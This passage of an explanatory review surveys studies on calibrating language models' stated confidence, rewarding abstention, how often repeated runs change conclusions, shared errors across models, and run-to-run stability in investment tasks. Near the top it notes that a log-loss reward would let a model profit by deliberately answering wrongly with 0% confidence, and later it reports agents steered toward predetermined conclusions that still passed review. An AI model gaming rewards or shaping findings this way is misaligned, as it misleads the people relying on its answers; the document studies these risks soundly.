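| 90% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Not every proper score works here. If log loss replaced the squared error, the expected reward for a model with a 50% chance of being right would be at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. This would earn more reward on average whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The squared error avoids the problem because the highest expected reward is $p^2$, which is above 0 for any answer that might be right.

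On HotpotQA, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for plain reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so RLCR did more than lower confidence overall. On the six other question sets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46, and its accuracy was slightly higher. Damani and colleagues also left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to judge its answers. This worked nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07, but less well on the other question sets, with an error of 0.24.

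### The cost in accuracy

The proof shows that the behaviour with the highest reward loses no accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that behaviour. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR noticeably reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 compared with plain GRPO. They attribute this to a conflict between the two parts of the reward. If an overconfident model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, making the right answers more likely raises its average confidence, while the calibration part pushes that average down. Both parts change the same parameters, so their effects partly cancel.

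An alternative, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state confidence. It trains the stated confidence partly towards the share of right answers in the group (75% if six of eight are right), which varies less than the outcome of a single answer. Across five mathematics tests, DCPO reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of plain GRPO.

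Lee and Lee's *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a single reward but has the model report two confidence figures, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. It adds a penalty for high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and for a difference between the two figures when the answer is right. The researchers trained three models on mathematics and also tested them on general reasoning and factual questions.

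| Starting model | Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, other | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
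| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR lost 0.6 to 7.4 points of accuracy in mathematics, and RL-ARC lost 0.3 to 2.8. Both greatly reduced calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where plain reinforcement learning did worst.

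RL-ARC's advantage may come partly from a general lowering of confidence. Because of its extra penalties, a model no longer maximizes its reward by reporting its true chance of being right. If both penalties had a weight of 1, the reward for an answer with a 70% chance of being right would be highest at a reported confidence of 0.7/(1 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 58%. Smaller weights would reduce this bias. Lowering confidence helps a model that is overconfident on new questions, but would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

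According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models trained with RLCR or DCPO still tend to state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. A model that almost always writes "95%" rarely writes "40%", so the algorithm has few chances to reward the lower figure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this problem by training the model on a wide range of confidence values derived from its own repeated answers. Doing this before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

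### Rewarding abstention

A developer can also use rewards to teach a model when to answer and when to abstain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave small models a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so answering is better than abstaining when $p$ exceeds $(1+r)/2$, which is 65% at $r = 0.3$.

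With this reward, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of medical exam questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% and its right answers from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it lost almost as many right answers as wrong ones. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose to about 82%. The test had only about 100 questions, so these figures could easily be several points off.

The smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question at $r = 0.3$. This is sensible for a model that can't distinguish the questions it would get right, because answering everything at its original accuracy of 46.8% would score about −0.06 per question, compared with 0.3 for always abstaining. Neither model abstained at $r = -0.5$, where the threshold is 25%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly among four options.

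On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never output "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model never abstained afterwards. Training it on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning led it to abstain on 39% of problems. Wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, and right answers from 50% to 35%.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a different reward, and its model lost less knowledge. The system searches for relevant documents and gives a response a reward of 1 if it doesn't contradict them and 0 if it does. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. A penalty for moving too far from the original model discourages the trained model from abstaining on everything. Across two sets of short questions, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from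 60.6% to 27.6% on average. When told to make its best guess, the model was about as accurate as before, so it still had the knowledge behind the answers it withheld.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training the answering model with training a separate selector that shows or withholds each answer. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B gave no clear improvement, but each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the approach. On TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence showed answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The selector therefore showed many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. On Natural Questions, without recalibration, the selector scored worse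 than always abstaining.

### Current frontier models

The studies above mainly tested open models rather than the leading commercial ones. The best recent evidence on the leading models is about how often they answer wrongly or abstain. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest score, 67. It was right on 79% of questions, so it was wrong on about 12% and gave a partial answer or none on about 9%.

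Fable 5.2's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, works out at about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had rates of 4%, the lowest of any model tested. Fable 5.2 took the top three net scores at different effort settings, the lowest of which was 64. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort therefore had a net score of at most 64, which, given its 4% hallucination rate, means it answered at most about 66% of questions correctly.

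The choice of model depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would fall to about 43. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would beat that score if it answered about half of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model preferable, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably abstained often, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

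Frontier models have improved quickly on this measure. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. It later reported scores of 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2's higher score isn't due to easier questions, because the current version of the test dropped those that had become too easy. The headline results don't include GPT-6.2 Astra.

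Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

None of these figures measures the calibration of stated confidence, and no such figure is readily available for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The closest evidence is the Sem-ECE study's results for older models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

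## Whether repeated runs reach different conclusions, and whether stable conclusions are right

Hallucination rates and net scores describe a model's average performance, but someone who relies on a single answer also needs to know whether another run would have reached the same conclusion. Comparing the texts word for word doesn't settle this, because two reports with hardly a sentence in common can both recommend approval, and a single "not" can reverse the conclusion of an otherwise identical report.

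Some studies compare the part of the output that a person would act on. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), for example, put 500 difficult legal disputes to each model 20 times at temperature 0. It counted a model as unstable on a dispute if the model's answer about which party should win changed between runs.

### Opposite labels for the same document

Makers of medical devices have to show that their documents meet each regulatory requirement. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested whether models judge such documents consistently. The 70 prompts used public US documents on blood glucose meters. For each prompt, a model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two services, and sent every prompt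 five times on each of two days.

One requirement called for at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In five runs on a single day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" runs disagreed because they chose different studies from the same document as evidence. The "Satisfied" run quoted a precision study that used ten meters, and the "Not satisfied" run quoted a study with too few measurements.

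The table shows on how many of the 70 prompts each part of the output differed among the five runs of the first day.

| Model and service | Full text | Passages cited | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 70 | 11 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 70 | 23 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 70 | 25 | 18 |

Most differences in wording left the label unchanged. The cited passages varied more than the labels, which matters because a human expert checks the passages. Over both days, 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service changed at least one label. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but one or two of its labels differed between the days, so a single-day test would have missed those changes.

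Suzuki's remedy is a system in which every stage is deterministic: extracting the text, splitting it into passages, retrieving the six most relevant ones and judging them. It runs the open model Gemma 4 31B in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. All 776 assessments stayed byte-for-byte identical when the run was interrupted, the order was changed or the work was moved to another machine with the same type of GPU. Switching to a different type of GPU changed 34 labels. Nobody outside Suzuki's company has yet reproduced these results.

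If someone edits a document or replaces the model, a deterministic system shows exactly which assessments change as a result. Determinism does not make the labels correct, and Suzuki did not measure how many were. In the glucose meter example, a deterministic system would have shown the expert only one of the three labels.

### Where data analyses part ways

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models to write programs that analysed public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The programs had to combine 12 annual files, identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year, and test whether this rate was related to the number of appointments. The study included 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature.

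The runs differed mainly in how they prepared the data. A record counted as a reappointment if the same person had held the same position in the same organization before, so how a program sorted records and broke ties affected which one came first. Some programs left out files or read the years differently, and some dropped records that named no organization. These choices changed the data used in the final calculation, and the estimates fell into distinct clusters.

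The estimated relationship was positive in some runs and negative in others. But most runs found no statistically significant relationship, as did a human analyst, so estimates with opposite signs often supported the same conclusion. A few runs would have led a reader to report a significant effect. The instructions left many details open, as a manager's instructions often do, and more precise ones might have reduced the variation. The models also could not inspect and correct their results.

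Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents write and run their own code in about 5,000 runs on three datasets. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, but runs still often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Removing the third of runs that an AI auditor judged invalid did not eliminate the disagreement. Human analysts disagree too. When 29 teams studied whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence and nine did not. Some of the disagreement between runs therefore arises because the questions allow several defensible analyses.

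### Stable totals and unstable decisions

Suppose two runs classify the same 100 documents as relevant or irrelevant, and each gets 80 right.

| | Second run right | Second run wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First run wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but 20 documents received different decisions. If $b$ of $n$ decisions change in one direction and $c$ in the other, then

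$$\text{difference in totals} = \frac{|b-c|}{n}, \qquad \text{share of decisions changed} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

Opposite changes cancel in the first formula but add up in the second. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the typical size of $b-c$ is about $\sqrt{b+c}$. With 20% of decisions changing, the totals would typically differ by about 4.5 percentage points on 100 documents and by 0.45 points on 10,000. A larger test therefore makes the total vary less, but it doesn't make individual decisions more reliable.

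*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports that two GPT-5.4 runs found almost the same number of eligible studies for a real literature review, but not all the same ones. Both runs used the same procedure to screen the titles and abstracts of 1,131 records on the social meaning of gaze and decide which studies to read in full. They kept 493 and 509 records, including 261 and 262 of the 316 studies that turned out to be eligible. But they disagreed on 94 records, 39 kept only by the first run and 55 only by the second. These included 29 eligible studies, 14 found only by the first run and 15 only by the second.

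Judgments changed more often in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), where GPT-4.1 judged which of two models had better answered each of 500 prompts. Repeating the test moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the outcomes (win, loss or tie). Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Most changes were in close calls. The outcome changed on 43% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as an exact tie, but on only about 5% of those with the widest margins. A user who records the margins could recheck just the close cases.

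The total matters most for comparing two models, though even a ranking can change between runs. Three identical runs of Yorke's judge ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28, because the models ranked near it had similar scores. Individual decisions matter more when each one affects a person. According to *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage*, ChatGPT 4o assigned only 72% of 3,831 eye-clinic referrals to the same category in all three runs.

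Newer models differ widely in how consistent their results are between runs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time. Of 30 flawed problems that the models should have rejected, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in its first three runs but only 12 in a later one. The data can't show whether the provider had changed the model or the first three runs had understated its normal variation.

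### How often stable answers are wrong

Ding (2026) examined answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. On most questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 runs gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. A smaller test with ten runs per question gave error rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

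These figures are imprecise, since the Claude test had only 48 questions and some of the official answers may be wrong. They also depend on how hard the questions are. Answers with more agreement across runs were still right more often in all 12 of Ding's main comparisons, though the relationship was weak. It was weaker for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose answers matched less often and were about as accurate.

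Agents repeat failures too. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded every time on 75.2% of general tasks and at least once on 91.3%, so it failed all three attempts on 8.7%. About a third of the tasks that it ever failed were therefore ones that it always failed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was about two-fifths. (An agent can fail three times in three different ways, so these aren't necessarily identical mistakes.)

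*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted cases in which an agent's sequence of actions varied little between runs of a hard task. The grading software marked 52 of 61 such cases wrong. About 30% of those were grading errors, which leaves roughly 36 real mistakes, or about 60% of the 61 cases.

Even on easy questions, models' errors are concentrated on certain tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, with four closely related versions of each task. The five best models were right in 96% to 98% of single runs. If their errors had been random, they would have answered all four versions correctly four times each (16 answers) on 52% to 72% of tasks. They actually did so on an average of 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the questions that a model failed produced an average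 of 3.7 wrong answers in six runs. The researchers selected questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates probably overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

Stable answers can also mislead when a professional question has no agreed answer. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. On 24 of them, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. Yet the median model gave the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs on 82% of the dilemmas. The variation in a model's recommendations was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were, so a patient who asked a model repeatedly would have had little indication that doctors disagree.

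### Why runs repeat the same mistake

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out why repeated runs agree on wrong answers. For each question, they estimated how strongly the GPT-4.1 models preferred each wrong answer, then simulated independent runs with those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers to the science questions, and 59% to 78% on AIME mathematics problems. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Because each run draws on the same preferences, more runs mostly confirm which answer the model prefers.

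The simulation doesn't explain where the preferences come from. Training is one likely source, because a misconception the model learned from its training text can affect every run. The format of the question can also contribute. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the sample was too small to estimate the drop precisely. Both models tested chose option D too rarely, whatever answer it contained.

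A model may also misread the same instruction every time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on eligibility rules with several levels of exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected one applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. In *Claw-Eval*, 55% of the failures that occurred in all three attempts began before or during tool use, when the agent did not read the necessary data, entered a wrong value or misread the instructions.

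Missing information has the same effect. Suzuki's system always gives the model the same six passages, so if the decisive passage isn't among them, the model judges without it in every run. Repeating only the judgement can't reveal that the passage is missing, but repeating the search with different terms might.

### Agreement between different models

A second model can expose errors that repetition can't. In the eligibility example, GPT-5.4 would have contradicted the two Claude models, although comparing those two with each other would have revealed nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models that judge the same claims make the same mistake:

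$$P(\text{both accept a false claim}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Choosing more accurate models can therefore help more than choosing less similar ones.

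Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations for pairs of open models from the same family and from different families, using one method of reading judgements from the models' internal activity. With that method, shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another method it rose slightly. When they used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

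They also propose a check that needs no answer key. A user asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong statement.

Figalová and colleagues' screening results allow a comparison between repeated runs and other kinds of second opinion. The last column shows how many eligible studies both members of a pair would have missed if their misses had been independent.

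| Pair | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5.4 runs | 40 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 21 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 and a human reviewer | 9 | 9 |
| The reviewer and a human team | 6 | 10 |

A different model was a better check than a second run, and a human reviewer was better still. Gemini kept 63% of all records, though, so using it would have meant much more reading. The table makes the last three pairs look better than they were, because only studies kept by at least one of four screenings could count as eligible, and both members of each of those pairs were among the four. The reviewer also made the final decisions on eligibility. Even so, the gap between 40 and 21 is large.

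Shared errors may not become rarer as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong, as did models from the same developer. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the same 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, though only about five matches would be expected by chance. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore better evidence that an answer is right than agreement between runs of one model, but much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

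### Rewording compared with repetition

A changed answer after rewording doesn't prove that the wording mattered, because the answer might have changed even with the same wording. Yorke therefore ran every version of the judge's instructions more than once. The "repetition alone" column averages the changes seen when each of the two versions was run again.

| Change to the original instructions | Outcomes changed | Repetition alone | Difference |
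|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points |
| Give a verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points |

Most of the changes in the first two rows would have happened without any rewording. Removing the reasoning had a much larger effect, although that version also dropped several other instructions. That version was far more repeatable than the original, with 5.6% of outcomes changing between runs, but its share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. An instruction can therefore make a judge more consistent partly by making it call more ties.

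These changes altered the judge's task. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared changes in emphasis with simple paraphrases. Describing a decision in value-laden language changed the models' choices 21 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Making the description more vivid had no additional effect on average.

The balance also depends on the output feature being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variation in originality on creative tasks to the prompt and 11% to repetition. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounts for 4% of the variation and repetition for 34%.

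Prompts that suggest a desired result can change conclusions the most. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these groups, depending on the dataset. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible, rather than implausible, had a modest effect.

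A reader may be unable to tell from the finished report how the prompt influenced an agent's conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different personas and obtained opposing conclusions from the same data. An AI review of the methods passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the prompts along with the code and data.

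## Investment analysis: how far answers change between runs

Investment work ranges from finding a number in an annual report, which has one right answer, to deciding what to buy, which takes judgement. The evidence suggests that a model's answers vary between runs partly because of the judgement a task requires, but also because of the length of the output and the number of decisions in a row.

### Finding figures and writing queries

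In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on three banking tasks. In one, the models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, such as what JPMorgan's net credit losses were in 2023, and cited their source. In another, they wrote short client messages with a fixed disclaimer. In the third, they turned plain requests into SQL database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at a temperature of 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows how many of the 16 outputs counted as identical, character for character.

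| Model | Report questions, temperature 0 | Report questions, temperature 0.2 | Client messages, temperature 0 | Database queries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Granite 3 8B | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Mistral Medium | 9 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the first four models, most of the variation came from the report questions. Some of these required the model to choose what to include, such as a request to list Citigroup's main risk factors. But the report questions also allowed freer wording than a database query, which is short and has few natural forms. Differences in judgement and differences in wording therefore explain the result equally well.

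### Whether larger models are less suitable

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. They classify gpt-oss-120b, which was consistent in only 2 of 16 runs (12.5%), as non-compliant. The smaller models were consistent in all 16. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that model size was the cause.

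The five models differ in more than size. Llama, with 70 billion parameters, was more consistent than Mistral Medium, which the researchers list at 40 billion or more. The model with 120 billion parameters uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. It also writes a chain of thought before it answers, which gives a tiny numerical difference more chances to change a word.

The serving systems also differed, with Qwen running on a local computer and the other four models on IBM's cloud service, where hardware and load may have varied between models. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts from a 235-billion-parameter model after removing batch effects, so a large model can be fully repeatable.

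Sixteen runs are also too few to show that a model is deterministic. A model that departs from its usual text in 5% of runs has a 44% chance of producing 16 identical outputs (0.95<sup>16</sup>). Such counts are also unstable. At a temperature of 0.2, 56% of Qwen's outputs on the report questions were identical with one request at a time, 94% with four at a time and 56% with sixteen.

Exact matching is stricter than necessary for an analyst who only wants the right figure. The researchers also defined a more useful measure, which counts a change only if the citations differ or a number moves by more than 5%. For Qwen's report answers at a temperature of 0.2, between 0% and 37.5% of runs had such a change. Their tables don't include this measure for gpt-oss-120b, so its differently worded answers may all have contained the same number.

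Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models they favour. Alibaba's Qwen did equally well at a temperature of 0, so the connection doesn't explain the result. They measured, in their words, "repeatability, not correctness", which is a bigger problem for their recommendation.

### Calculations and trading programs

In *QuantEval*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a quantitative finance test three times each on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, at a temperature of 0.7. The test has 660 questions about financial knowledge, 855 calculations and 60 requests for a trading program. Each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points across the three runs, both on the knowledge questions and on the calculations. The number of programs that ran without failing varied by two or three out of 60.

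These are total scores, so changes from right to wrong cancel changes from wrong to right. If answers are equally likely to change in either direction, a spread of 0.45 points implies that about 3% of answers switched between right and wrong from one run to the next. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect the totals, and Kang and colleagues don't report agreement on individual questions.

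The scores also follow an improbable pattern. For all three models, on both knowledge and calculations, the second run scored about half a point below the first and the third scored slightly above it. If the runs were independent, all six sets of three scores would fall in the same order only about one time in 7,800. Each first-run score also equals the score the paper reports for a temperature of 0. *QuantEval* is therefore weak evidence that repeated runs agree.

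### Scoring stocks

The best evidence of stability comes from a task that requires judgement. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a leading commercial model rate every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, on each trading day from April 2025. The scale ran from −5 (strong sell) to +5 (strong buy). The model searched the web for each rating, so a score could change because of random sampling or different search results.

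To test stability, the researchers asked about each of 30 stocks roughly 350 times. The ranking of the stocks barely changed over repeated queries on the same date, with a rank correlation of 0.902, where 1 means an identical order. When they randomly split the queries for each stock and date in half, the average scores of the two halves had a correlation of 0.942. But the averages had a correlation of only 0.629 with the main study's scores, which came from single queries.

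An average is less noisy because random errors partly cancel. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable rating for that stock and day and a random error that changes with every query. If two single queries have a correlation of $r$, the averages of two sets of $k$ queries have a correlation of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

A single query has a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with the average of a very large number of queries. If random error is the only reason the correlation is 0.629 rather than 1, then $r$ is 0.629<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.40.

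| Queries in each average | Correlation between two such averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.94 |

The same model can therefore produce very stable averages and quite noisy single scores. The calculation may overstate the noise because Chen and Pu collected the single scores in separate sessions, and the search results or the model version may have differed between them.

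Chen and Pu describe the random noise as negligible, which is true of averages over many queries. But their trading strategy used one query per stock and bought the 20 stocks with the highest scores each day, so a stock near the cut-off could enter or leave the list by chance. The scores still had some value, since the 20 stocks gained about 50% by January 2026, compared with about 26% for the index, but nine months is a short test. Averaging several queries per stock would show whether less noisy scores lead to better stock picks.

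### Choosing a portfolio

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models a simulated investment task. Each model read noisy market signals, rated the market's risk from 0 to 100 and divided its money among assets with low, medium and high volatility. The researchers sorted the portfolios into five categories from cautious to aggressive. They repeated each of three market conditions 30 times and cleared the model's memory between runs.

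| Model | Spread of risk ratings | Runs with the most common decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.3% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.0% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.9% | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 12.0% | 97% |

The spread is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average rating, so a spread of 12% around an average rating of 50 is a standard deviation of 6 points. Grok 4 had the least stable ratings but almost always made the same decision at a given level of risk. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions were the least stable. If the 70% share for its most common decision held at every level of risk, two runs at the same level would produce different decisions at least 42% of the time.

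The last column probably overstates how often an investor would get the same portfolio twice, because Sun and colleagues calculated it among runs with similar risk ratings. If one run rates the risk at 30 and invests aggressively, while another rates the same market at 60 and invests cautiously, both can count as consistent even though the investor would get two different portfolios.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results are the clearest evidence against a simple link between how much judgement a task requires and how much answers vary between runs. The task had no single right answer, yet the model's ratings and decisions hardly changed.

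### Trading day after day

Variation was much larger when models traded repeatedly. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models trade Bitcoin once a day throughout 2025. Each day, the model received recent prices and common technical indicators and answered "buy", "hold" or "sell". Buying invested all the money and selling converted everything to cash, with no trading costs. Each model traded through the year five times at a temperature of 0 and five times at 0.7.

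| Model | Agreement between pairs of runs, temperature 0 | Range of returns, temperature 0 | Range of returns, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | −20% to +5% | −15% to +10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | −40% to +10% | −30% to −10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | −30% to +10% | −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | −40% to −10% | −40% to +20% |

The figures are approximate, and the paper elsewhere gives DeepSeek's best return at a temperature of 0 as +40%. Gemini 3 Pro was the least consistent model. At a temperature of 0, any two of its runs chose the same action on 36% to 48% of days. One run lost nearly half its money, while others roughly broke even.

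Drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, also differed between runs. DeepSeek and Grok each had a run that ended with a loss of at least 40%, so each had a drawdown at least that large. Another DeepSeek run at the same setting made a profit, and an investor who had tested only that run would have been badly misled about the risk.

Returns can diverge even if two runs almost always choose the same action, because the effect of "hold" depends on what the account contains. Suppose two runs own Bitcoin, and one day the first sells all of it while the second holds. Both then hold for 30 days while the price falls by 20%. Their actions match on 30 of 31 days, but the first run has lost nothing and the second has lost 20%. The gap remains even if both runs trade identically afterwards. GPT-5.2 chose "hold" on about 80% of days, so a single different trade could affect its results for weeks.

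Lowering the temperature didn't reliably make the runs more consistent. DeepSeek's runs agreed more often at 0 than at 0.7, but their returns were further apart. GPT-5.2 behaved almost identically at both temperatures. The setting may have had no effect, since OpenAI's recent models often don't accept it. Five runs give only a rough idea of the range, which can only widen with more runs.

Zhang and colleagues recommend having models write trading rules as programs instead of trading directly. The same six models wrote 35,190 programs, which the researchers tested on five years of prices for seven assets. On requests from real-world sources, a model's five programs for one request typically varied about a tenth as much in performance as its programs for different requests. A program applies the same rule throughout, so randomness enters only when the model writes it, whereas a model that trades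 directly makes a new decision every day. The results for the two methods aren't directly comparable, however, because the direct trading test used one asset and one year.

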